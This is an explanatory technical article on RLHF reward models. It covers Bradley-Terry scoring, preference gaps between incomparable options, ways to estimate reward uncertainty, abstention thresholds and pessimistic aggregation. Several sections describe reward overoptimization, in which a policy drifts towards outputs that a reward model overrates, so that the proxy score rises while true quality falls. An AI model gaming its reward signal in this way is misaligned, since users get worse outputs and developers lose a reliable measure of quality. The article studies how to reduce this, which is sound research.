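# Reward Model Uncertainty and Abstention as Substitutes for Preference Gaps

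## How reward models rank outputs, and what a preference gap is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when no automatic test can determine whether an output is good, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a summary. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a numerical score. Developers then train the original model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly.

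A reward model gives each output a single number as a score. Any two numbers can be compared, so the model ranks every pair of outputs, including pairs that people would decline to rank. A preference gap, or incomparability, is the absence of any ranking between two options, and single scores cannot represent it. Some reward models also estimate how uncertain their scores are, for instance by comparing several models trained on the same task. This estimate might substitute for a preference gap if pairs were left unranked when the model is too uncertain about which output is better. Whether that works depends on how the scores are produced and what an optimizer does with them.

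### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers while training a policy on the model's scores. For language models, people compare texts instead of clips. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which developers first fine-tune a language model on high-quality data, then sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer.

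The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers and $r$ for the score. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

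$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Each labelled pair raises one score and lowers the other, strongly if the current prediction is wrong and hardly at all if it is already confident and right. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as the most common objective for reward models.

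Statisticians have long used the same formula to rank sports teams, which each play many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, compare reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so its score comes mostly from generalization. The network learns which features of a text go with being chosen and scores all other texts by those features. Almost every ranking it produces is therefore of answers that no person has compared.

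### From scores to a policy

Developers rarely maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

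$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The consequence for a single pair is easiest to see as a ratio, the form it takes in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

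Any difference in score shifts the odds, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.005$ in its experiments, so a score lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move toward it.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but still shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. The top-scoring answer is selected however small its lead, so the size of the score gap doesn't affect the result.

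Both methods suffer from overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against those, and found that the gold score rose and then declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same pattern in a numerical example with five possible outputs. True reward starts at about 0.31, rises to roughly 0.68 as $n$ grows, then falls towards 0.10 as selection converges on one poor output that the reward model overrates.

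More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Multiplying the comparisons by a hundred adds only 4.6 to $\log M$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization doesn't increase the achievable gain because the comparisons provide no more information.

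These experiments assume that each output has a true score, which the reward model gets wrong. The gold model outputs a scalar, so its labels contain no preference gaps, and the experiments would never count it as an error if a policy learned to favour one of two incomparable outputs. Showing that a method reduces overoptimization therefore does not yet show that it handles preference gaps correctly.

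### Completeness, indifference and gaps

The vocabulary comes from decision theory. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the axioms of rational choice, defines its terms using one relation, "at least as preferred as", written $\succeq$. Preferences are complete if, for any two options $X$ and $Y$, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. A person is indifferent between $X$ and $Y$ if both hold, and has a preference gap between them if neither does.

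The distinction is clear in theory, but a single choice doesn't reveal it, because someone torn between two options and someone indifferent between them may both pick either one. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore distinguishes them with the sweetening test, in which one option is improved slightly and the person is asked to choose again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose a person ranks neither above the other, and then the legal career is improved by a small pay rise. If the person had ranked the two as exactly equal, they would now prefer the legal career. Many people would still be torn, which means they hadn't ranked the two as equal. A very large rise might settle the choice, but there would still have been a preference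 gap, because a gap only has to survive some improvements.

Philosophers dispute whether such cases are real gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser does not know which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. The first view matters here because, if every apparent gap were ignorance, a reward model that accurately reported its uncertainty would leave nothing out, but it would miss any gaps that remain even with full knowledge of the options.

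Unlike ties, preference gaps are not transitive. Suppose $L$ is law, $M$ is music and $L^+$ is law with the pay rise. $L$ and $M$ are unranked, and so are $M$ and $L^+$, but $L^+$ is clearly better than $L$. A score that recorded both gaps as ties would need $r(L) = r(M)$ and $r(M) = r(L^+)$. Since equality between numbers is transitive, $r(L)$ would then equal $r(L^+)$, and the score would not reflect the pay rise.

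A reward model can be given a tolerance band, which treats two outputs as unranked whenever their scores differ by no more than some $\varepsilon$. The band can accommodate the three careers, but not a fourth option, $M^+$, which is music with its own small pay rise. People rank $L^+$ over $L$ and $M^+$ over $M$, so each of those differences must exceed $\varepsilon$, and their sum must exceed $2\varepsilon$. People do not rank $L^+$ against $M$, or $M^+$ against $L$, so each of those differences can be at most $\varepsilon$, and their sum at most $2\varepsilon$. But both sums equal $r(L^+) + r(M^+) - r(L) - r(M)$, so no assignment of scores can satisfy both conditions, whatever the width of the band.

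The Bradley-Terry model has a reasonable defence against all this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a messy feedback process and disclaims any view that human values are literally scalar. That is fair as statistics, but the optimizer still works on the approximation, and the formula for $\pi^*$ uses the scores in the same way whether or not they are meant literally.

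### What a prediction of one half can mean

The nearest thing to a preference gap in a standard reward model is a predicted probability of one half. At least four situations produce it, and they differ in what happens when annotators supply more labels or someone improves one of the outputs.

| Why the prediction is one half | Many more labels on the same pair | A slight improvement to one output |
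|---|---|---|
| The outputs are equal in value | Stays at one half | Favours the improved output |
| The model is ignorant | Moves to wherever people's preference lies | Depends on that preference |
| Annotators are divided | Stays at one half | Changes little if both camps hold firm views |
| The outputs are incomparable | Stays at one half if people pick arbitrarily | Stays at one half |

Disagreement among annotators is easy to mistake for incomparability. If half the annotators firmly prefer the frank answer and half the gentle one, slightly improving the frank answer changes almost nobody's choice, so the group passes the test for a preference gap even though no individual annotator has one. Pooled pairwise labels do little to distinguish the two cases. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three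 or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

Ignorance hides just as well. Suppose a reward model comes with a distribution over its score difference, $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, and that this distribution is normal with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) + \sigma(-\Delta) = 1$, and $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ have the same distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta) + \sigma(-\Delta)] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

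for every value of $s$. With $s = 0.1$ the model is nearly certain that the outputs are close to equal. With $s = 10$ it holds that one is probably far better and has no idea which. The expected probability is identical.

The effect also occurs when the mean is nonzero. An appendix to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, shows that the sigmoid flattens towards a constant one half as Gaussian noise in the rewards grows. With a mean lead of 2, the predicted preference probability is 0.88 without noise and about 0.58 with $s = 10$.

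To tell these cases apart one has to look behind the average, and the usual way is to split the uncertainty in two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more evidence could remove it. Label noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that would remain in people's answers even if the model knew the true scores. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that a candidate reward model $\theta$ predicts, the variance of the label divides as

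$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{label noise}}.$$

If a set of candidate models all predict 0.5, the variance is 0.25, and all of it is label noise. If half of them instead predict 0.99 and half 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.24 of it is now epistemic. The Bradley-Terry model assigns all the randomness in the labels to the sigmoid, so, as *RewardUQ* points out, any uncertainty left in the scores counts as epistemic. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

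A preference gap fits neither half of this split. The person choosing between law and music may already know everything relevant about both, and has no definite ranking to misreport. How the gap appears in a reward model's training data depends on how the people collecting the data handled it.

### What becomes of an unrankable pair

Annotation interfaces often require annotators to pick a side even when they have no preference. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Most developers then reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" on either kind of scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators generally have no way to say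 that two outputs are incomparable, and calls the alignment procedure flawed from the start for that reason.

If people who have no preference between two outputs choose arbitrarily when forced to pick one, the label is noise. With enough repeated labels, the two scores would end up equal, but with only one label per pair, each arbitrary choice pushes them apart. People with no preference on the merits could instead choose based on length or a confident tone, and a reward model will learn that habit as readily as a real preference.

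The usual treatment of noisy labels adds a further distortion. Sun and colleagues explicitly state the common assumption that annotators make more mistakes the closer the true scores are. Inconsistent answers then count as evidence that two outputs are nearly equal. That inference is wrong for the choice between law and music, which is hard because the careers differ so much.

The second option is to record a tie. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate answers for "equally good" and "unable to compare", and stored the first as a label of one half for each clip. The loss on such a pair, $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, so training pulls the two scores together. This is correct for real ties, but it turns a preference gap into indifference. At the KL-regularized optimum, equal scores leave the odds between law and music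 where the reference policy had them. The problem appears once the pay rise is added, because whatever raises the score of $L^+$ above that of $L$ raises it above that of $M$ by the same amount.

Pairs that the contractors could not compare never entered the database. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) report in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that discarding such pairs is still a common workaround, and object that it treats a rational response as a failure of the annotator. They distinguish outputs that are hard to compare because the request is ambiguous or information is incomplete from those that are hard to compare because objectives really conflict, as speed and safety do in driving. They argue that an annotator's refusal to choose shows where the conflict lies. Deleting the pair loses that information and does not create a preference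 gap, because the model still scores both outputs, relying entirely on what it learned from other pairs.

Suppose, then, that annotators decline to rank a reply recommending law against one recommending music, and that the reward model, generalizing from unrelated comparisons, happens to score music 0.02 higher. At $\beta = 0.005$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of music by $e^4$, or about 55. It would recommend music to nearly everyone who asked, based on a ranking that nobody holds. Developers who want preference gaps want to prevent this. A reward model that signalled high uncertainty about the 0.02 difference might prevent it too, provided that the signal still leaves the two replies unranked when one of the careers pays slightly more, and after a policy has been trained against the signal.

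## How a reward model can signal that it does not know

An ordinary reward model might give the same score to an answer much like thousands in its training data and to one unlike any of them, so the score alone doesn't show how well the data support it. To judge that, developers need to know what other scores would have fitted the same comparisons about as well. They can train several reward models and see how far the scores differ, or train one and calculate how loosely the data determine its weights. A reward model can also output a variance with each score, but that variance mainly reflects noise in the labels.

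### Full ensembles

The most direct method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is to train the whole reward model several times. Each model is trained on the same pool of comparisons, but starts with different random weights in its scoring layer and receives the data in a different order. At test time, every model scores the answer. The average is the score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Five models need about five times as much compute and storage as one.

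The spread in the members' scores measures ignorance, because the members should agree on a score if the comparisons determine it. Otherwise, random differences in training make them disagree. Noisy labels alone do not cause this disagreement. If annotators split evenly on a pair that they have labelled many times, every member learns a score difference near zero.

How much the members disagree also depends on whether they share a pretraining run. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out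 of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more, including about answers that models from other runs rated poorly, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed understates its uncertainty. Varying the pretraining seed means repeating the step that takes the most compute, and the largest models in that experiment had only 3 billion parameters.

Small ensembles also give poor estimates of reward variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from $m$ members as $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$, which is about 71% for five members and still about 32% for twenty.

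### The constant that comparisons leave open

Raw scores from different ensemble members are not comparable, because each member can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt. Suppose three members score a reply recommending law at 2, 7 and −3, and one recommending music at 1, 6 and −4. All three put law ahead by exactly 1, but the standard deviation of each reply's scores is 5, which looks like deep uncertainty. Taking the lowest score as a worst case would be no better, because the third member supplies it for both replies and the other two members' scores are ignored.

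Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. The constant has no effect on the preference loss, so the penalty can set it at little cost to the predicted preferences. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't need it, because the ratings themselves fix the level.

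Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The models scored each answer on a scale from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Median variance of the better answer's score | Median variance of its lead over the worse answer |
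|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard cases | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Judged by individual scores, the ten models were about as uncertain on reasoning as anywhere else, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. On the lead of one answer over the other, which is all that a ranking depends on, the figure for reasoning was 0.1. The two variances are linked by

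$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2),$$

and an estimator that reports only a variance for each answer throws away the last term.

### Ensembles that share a backbone

Most of a reward model is its backbone, the body of a language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a long vector called the embedding. A small final layer, the head, turns the embedding into a score. Giving one backbone several heads makes an ensemble that needs little more compute than a single model.

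Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three linear heads on one backbone with three separate models of 1.3 billion parameters. The shared version limited overoptimization about as well after one pass over the data as the separate models did after three passes each. However, they cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the model's errors on summarization. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the tasks differ.

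If the backbone is frozen, fitting a linear head is a convex problem, so heads trained for long enough on the same data tend to end up with the same weights wherever they start. Their agreement would then show only that they had converged. To counter this, *RewardUQ* trains its ensemble of 20 small two-layer heads with a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point. How much the heads differ therefore depends partly on how strong the developers make the penalty.

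Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between separate heads and separate models. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. Members of an ensemble of adapters can therefore differ throughout the network, while the large matrices are stored only once. Scoring is still slow, because each adapter needs its own pass through the whole model. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found that on question-answering tasks, running ten passes one after another kept peak memory at the level of a single adapter but took much longer.

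Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained model to imitate an ensemble by switching off random parts of the network on each scoring run. *RewardUQ* places the dropout just before the final layer, so the 20 runs can reuse a single embedding. Like the other ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout measures ignorance, provided that the variation it introduces resembles what the data would allow.

### A Gaussian around one trained model

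The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could move before the model fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied it to the LoRA weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. They first trained the model in the usual way, with a mild penalty on large weights, to reach the single most probable setting $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$ (for "maximum a posteriori"). They then computed the Hessian, $H$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves at that point. The flatter the loss is in a given direction, the less closely the data determine the weights in that direction, so the inverse, $H^{-1}$, serves as the covariance of a Gaussian distribution over the weights.

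The last step carries that distribution over to the scores. If $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the LoRA weights, treating the network as linear near $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$ gives

$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(r_{\mathrm{MAP}}(x,y),\; g^\top H^{-1} g\big).$$

This variance also measures ignorance, since it shrinks as more comparisons make the loss steeper. Replacing $g$ with $g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)$ gives the variance of one response's lead over the other. The method needs no second model or repeated sampling, but Samplawski and colleagues found that it ran more slowly than a plain adapter and that its memory use grew far faster with model size than any other tested method's.

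Their results are also a reason to expect less of Bayesian methods in general. The advantage over ordinary training was clear with small training sets but disappeared as the sets grew. Temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence by dividing all of a model's outputs by one fitted constant, was often competitive. For a reward model, though, temperature scaling would shrink every lead by the same factor. It could make the probabilities right on average but could not show that one small lead was better supported than another of the same size.

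A Bayesian last layer applies the Laplace idea to the head alone. The backbone stays frozen, the score is $r = \theta^\top z$ for an embedding $z$, and only $\theta$ has a distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests,

$$\sigma^2(x,y) = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs and $\lambda$ sets the initial uncertainty. Each answer gets a mean $\mu(x,y)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ for one pass through the backbone and, as Hahami and colleagues note, one matrix-vector product whose cost grows with the square of the embedding's length. For 4,096 numbers that is about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible beside a pass through a model with billions of weights. The price is that the calculation takes the embedding for granted. It covers ignorance about how to weigh the features but not about whether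 the backbone extracts the right ones.

$H$ contains only differences between the embeddings of paired answers. If a direction in the embedding encodes only the prompt's topic, it cancels in every training pair, as the per-prompt constant does, and its variance stays at $1/\lambda$ however many comparisons people supply. This uncertainty raises the variance of each single score but cancels in the variance of a lead.

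### Heads that output a variance

Some reward models produce a variance as a direct output. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained 8-billion-parameter models on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the head gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training minimizes

$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \log s,$$

where $R$ is the rating. A single pass yields both numbers, so the extra cost is almost nothing.

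Lou and colleagues interpret this variance as label noise, and measure ignorance separately by training three such models and taking the largest gap between their scores. But the variance can include ignorance too. For any group of answers that the network treats alike, the loss is smallest when $s^2$ equals the average squared error of $\mu$, whether the error comes from raters who disagree or from a network that can't predict ratings on which they all agree. Their own test suggests that the variance includes some ignorance, because it rose sharply on arithmetic, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar material and on which raters should rarely disagree.

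An alternative loss penalizes the squared distance between the rating and a score sampled from the distribution. On average that penalty is $(R-\mu)^2 + s^2$, so minimizing it pushes the variance towards zero. This loss gave better accuracy on RewardBench, at 92.9% against 91.7% with one starting model and 89.9% against 87.6% with another, but Lou and colleagues kept the first loss for all their work on uncertainty.

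*RewardUQ* rejects a variance of this kind for models trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model puts all the noise in the labels. A variance head assumes instead that the reward itself is random. Pairwise labels provide little evidence about which assumption is right. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, the split could come from a reward difference of 0.41 with no noise in the reward, or from a larger difference with some noise. Calling the spread of an ensemble "epistemic" is therefore partly a modelling choice. Neither assumption allows for a pair of answers that has no ranking.

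A reward model can also represent uncertainty about a pair of answers directly. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a head that outputs a utility and a confidence for each answer. The two utilities determine the mean $\mu$ of a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer wins, and the two confidences add up to its concentration $\tau$. With $\mu = 0.5$, a concentration of 2 makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, while a concentration of 200 keeps the distribution close to one half. In principle, this distinguishes pairs for which the model has little information from pairs that it has good grounds to rate as even.

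What $\tau$ measures in practice is less clear. The model reads $N$ sample comparisons in its prompt before judging a new pair, and Hong and colleagues prove that their loss is smallest at $\tau = 2 + N/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the weight of a penalty that keeps the distribution broad. This formula does not depend on the pair, and repeating the calculation for a pair on which annotators split gives the same optimum. Any variation in $\tau$ between pairs with the same number of samples comes from how imperfectly the network fits them, so it is at best an indirect sign of ignorance.

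### A threshold for leaving a pair unranked

*RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval $r \pm k u$, where $r$ is the answer's score, $u$ is the uncertainty of that score, and $k$ sets the interval's width. The ranking of two answers counts as confident if their intervals are disjoint and unconfident if they overlap. A system built on this rule could abstain by returning no ranking when the intervals overlap. For example, suppose two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.2. At $k=2$, the intervals run from 0.6 to 1.8 and from 0 to 0.8, so they overlap and the system would leave the pair unranked. At $k=1$, they are disjoint and the first answer ranks higher.

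The same rule can be stated in probabilities. Applying the sigmoid to the smallest and largest plausible leads gives bounds on the chance that a person prefers the first answer. In the example at $k=2$, the bounds are 0.45 and 0.86. The intervals overlap exactly when one half lies within these bounds.

The value of $k$ is tuned. *RewardUQ* sets it to 2 for the small heads and for dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer, so the same nominal uncertainty leads to abstention under one estimator and a ranking under another. The rule is also stricter than necessary, because the sum of the two uncertainties is never smaller than the standard deviation of the lead and can be far larger, as on the reasoning questions. The centring penalty reduces this excess, which disappears when the two scores sum to exactly zero in every member of an ensemble.

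Lou and colleagues instead set their threshold on individual responses and discard any whose uncertainty exceeds it. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rises as they lower the threshold. But discarding a response removes it from every comparison, including easy ones, such as a comparison with a slightly better version of the same response.

### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, tests four of these methods under one procedure: the 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer. Some models start from general-purpose Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others start from Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The paper tunes every method on about 62,000 comparisons, repeats the training on sets of 77,000 and 273,000, and evaluates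 on RewardBench. It tests the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

Plain accuracy ignores abstention, so the main measure rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident mistakes. With $w$ for accuracy, and $CT$ and $CF$ for the shares of all pairs that a model ranks confidently and rightly or confidently and wrongly, it is

$$RS = \frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}.$$

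A model that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and never abstains scores about 0.40. If it abstained on 30 of the 80 pairs it ranks correctly and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong, it would score 0.48. A model that abstains on every pair scores zero.

No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer did best in most, but fell behind the ensemble of small heads after training on the 62,000 comparisons. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Both methods with a frozen backbone did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the backbone. Since most earlier work started from general-purpose models, some of its disappointing uncertainty estimates may be due to the starting model rather than the estimator. Larger models brought diminishing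 returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The four methods had similar calibration. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often people actually preferred the answer, stayed below 0.1 on the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The average amount by which the probability bounds missed the observed frequency stayed below 0.01. Across all runs, this second measure was typically no more than 0.04, though it jumped for the small heads at 32 billion parameters. Low values on it are easier to achieve than they look, since bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give zero error. Hahami and colleagues identify the labels as one source of poor calibration, because Bradley-Terry training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. They recommend keeping the strength of the preference and training on it.

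These results support using the estimators to flag likely mistakes. Like the experiments with a gold reward model, they do not test for preference gaps, because every pair in RewardBench has a designated better answer.

### Which patterns of abstention are possible

The careers in law and music, with and without a pay rise, offer a harder test. A tolerance band of fixed width could not rank $L^+$ above $L$ and $M^+$ above $M$ while leaving $L^+$ against $M$ and $M^+$ against $L$ unranked, and one might hope that intervals of varying width could. They can't. Let each career have an interval from $\mathrm{lo}$ to $\mathrm{hi}$. The two rankings require $\mathrm{hi}(L) < \mathrm{lo}(L^+)$ and $\mathrm{hi}(M) < \mathrm{lo}(M^+)$. The two abstentions require $\mathrm{lo}(L^+) \le \mathrm{hi}(M)$ and $\mathrm{lo}(M^+) \le \mathrm{hi}(L)$. Together these give

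$$\mathrm{hi}(L) < \mathrm{lo}(L^+) \le \mathrm{hi}(M) < \mathrm{lo}(M^+) \le \mathrm{hi}(L),$$

which is impossible. However good the estimator, overlapping intervals around single scores cannot produce the pattern.

A reward model can signal that it does not know which of two options is better by ranking them only when one's lead in estimated reward exceeds two standard deviations of that lead. Suppose it scores a law career ($L$) and a music career ($M$) equally, with a standard deviation of 1 on the lead, and values a pay rise in either at 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It then ranks law with the pay rise ($L^+$) above $L$, because the lead of 0.2 exceeds the threshold of 0.1. It leaves $L^+$ and $M$ unranked, because the lead is again 0.2 but the threshold is about 2. The same holds with the careers exchanged. The threshold is lower for $L^+$ and $L$ because they differ only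 in pay, so the uncertainty about law as a career cancels. Ensembles, Laplace approximations and Bayesian last layers all contain the covariance needed for this calculation, though many of their users reduce it to one variance per answer.

The pattern lasts only while data are scarce. If annotators who are torn between the careers have to choose, they may pick each about equally often. Thousands more labels would then leave the estimated lead near zero but shrink its standard deviation. Once the standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.05, $L^+$ leads $M$ by 0.2, which exceeds the threshold of 0.14, so the model ranks law with the pay rise above music even though the annotators are as torn as before.

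## The case for pessimism about uncertain rewards

A developer who distrusts a reward model's ranking of two outputs can still rank them. A common approach is pessimism, which keeps a score for every output but lowers it in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty. Researchers developed pessimistic methods to prevent overoptimization. Treating these methods as a substitute for preference gaps is an interpretation of that work, not something the researchers proposed.

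A good argument supports this interpretation. Music's unfounded 0.02 lead over law does harm only when an optimizer acts on it. If pessimism keeps the optimizer away from outputs whose ranking is unfounded, users get the protection they wanted from a preference gap, and whether the scores themselves still leave a gap matters mainly in theory.

Common training methods make the danger worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, scores of 0 and 0.02 become −1 and +1, the same as scores of 0 and 2 would. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), this step ignores how reliable the scores are, and calibrated uncertainty estimates reduced the resulting errors on three preference datasets.

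An optimizer also tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 on average, and with 1,000 answers by about 3.2. If the errors are larger for some answers than for others, the top-scoring answer will usually be one of those. Scores can therefore be right on average but too high for the answers an optimizer picks, so lowering the uncertain scores corrects a predictable error.

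Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give a minimal example with two answers. One scores slightly higher, but its score is much more uncertain. They consider the other answer more reasonable, but ordinary training favors the riskier one.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

With an ensemble, developers have to turn several scores into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

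$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

Suppose five reward models score a familiar answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and an unfamiliar one at 3, 3, 3, 0 and −1. The unfamiliar answer has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.0. But the familiar answer ranks higher by minimum score, 0.9 to −1, and by mean score with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, about 1.0 to 0.08.

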